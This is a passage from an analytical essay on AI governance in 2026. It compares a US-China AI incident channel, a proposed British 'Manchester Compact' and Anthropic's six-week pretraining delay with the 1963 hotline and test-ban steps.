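The closest recent parallel to the hotline came without a crisis on the scale of Cuba. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed this the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the summit, economic officials had met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI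 incident reporting channel*. Lawfare had earlier published a proposal for an AI hotline that cited the 1963 agreement.

This is evidence against the view that governments will agree on nothing until disaster strikes. But the channel requires very little of either country. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs" and noted that Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Smaller scares may also have helped. Prominent people had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation, and Chesterman thought the politics had begun to change by mid-year because people worried about cyberattacks after Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview.

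On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails it would have. People should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. As announced, none of these limits the capability of the models a company may train, which is what we would expect if states reached the 1963 agreements because they had to give up little.

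Burnham did have a recent shock to point to, a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department. The government said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. But he justified the compact mainly by warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He used the attack chiefly to argue for better defenses at home, including a review of every department's cybersecurity. The response so far resembles the one to WannaCry, a limited attack that changed British practice more than international rules. Britain is also preparing a text of sorts. Its AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

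The same day, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had given the speed of recent progress as the first reason for slowing down. So at least one developer delayed training because of what it expected, without waiting for an accident.

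Anthropic's six-week delay is weak evidence about governments, because a company can delay its own model without anyone else's consent. The delay also sacrificed fairly little. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland's group estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

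Anthropic's delay resembles Kennedy's promise in June 1963 not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests, which was also a voluntary step taken before any treaty. But Kennedy's promise held for as long as other countries refrained from testing, while Anthropic planned to start training in January.
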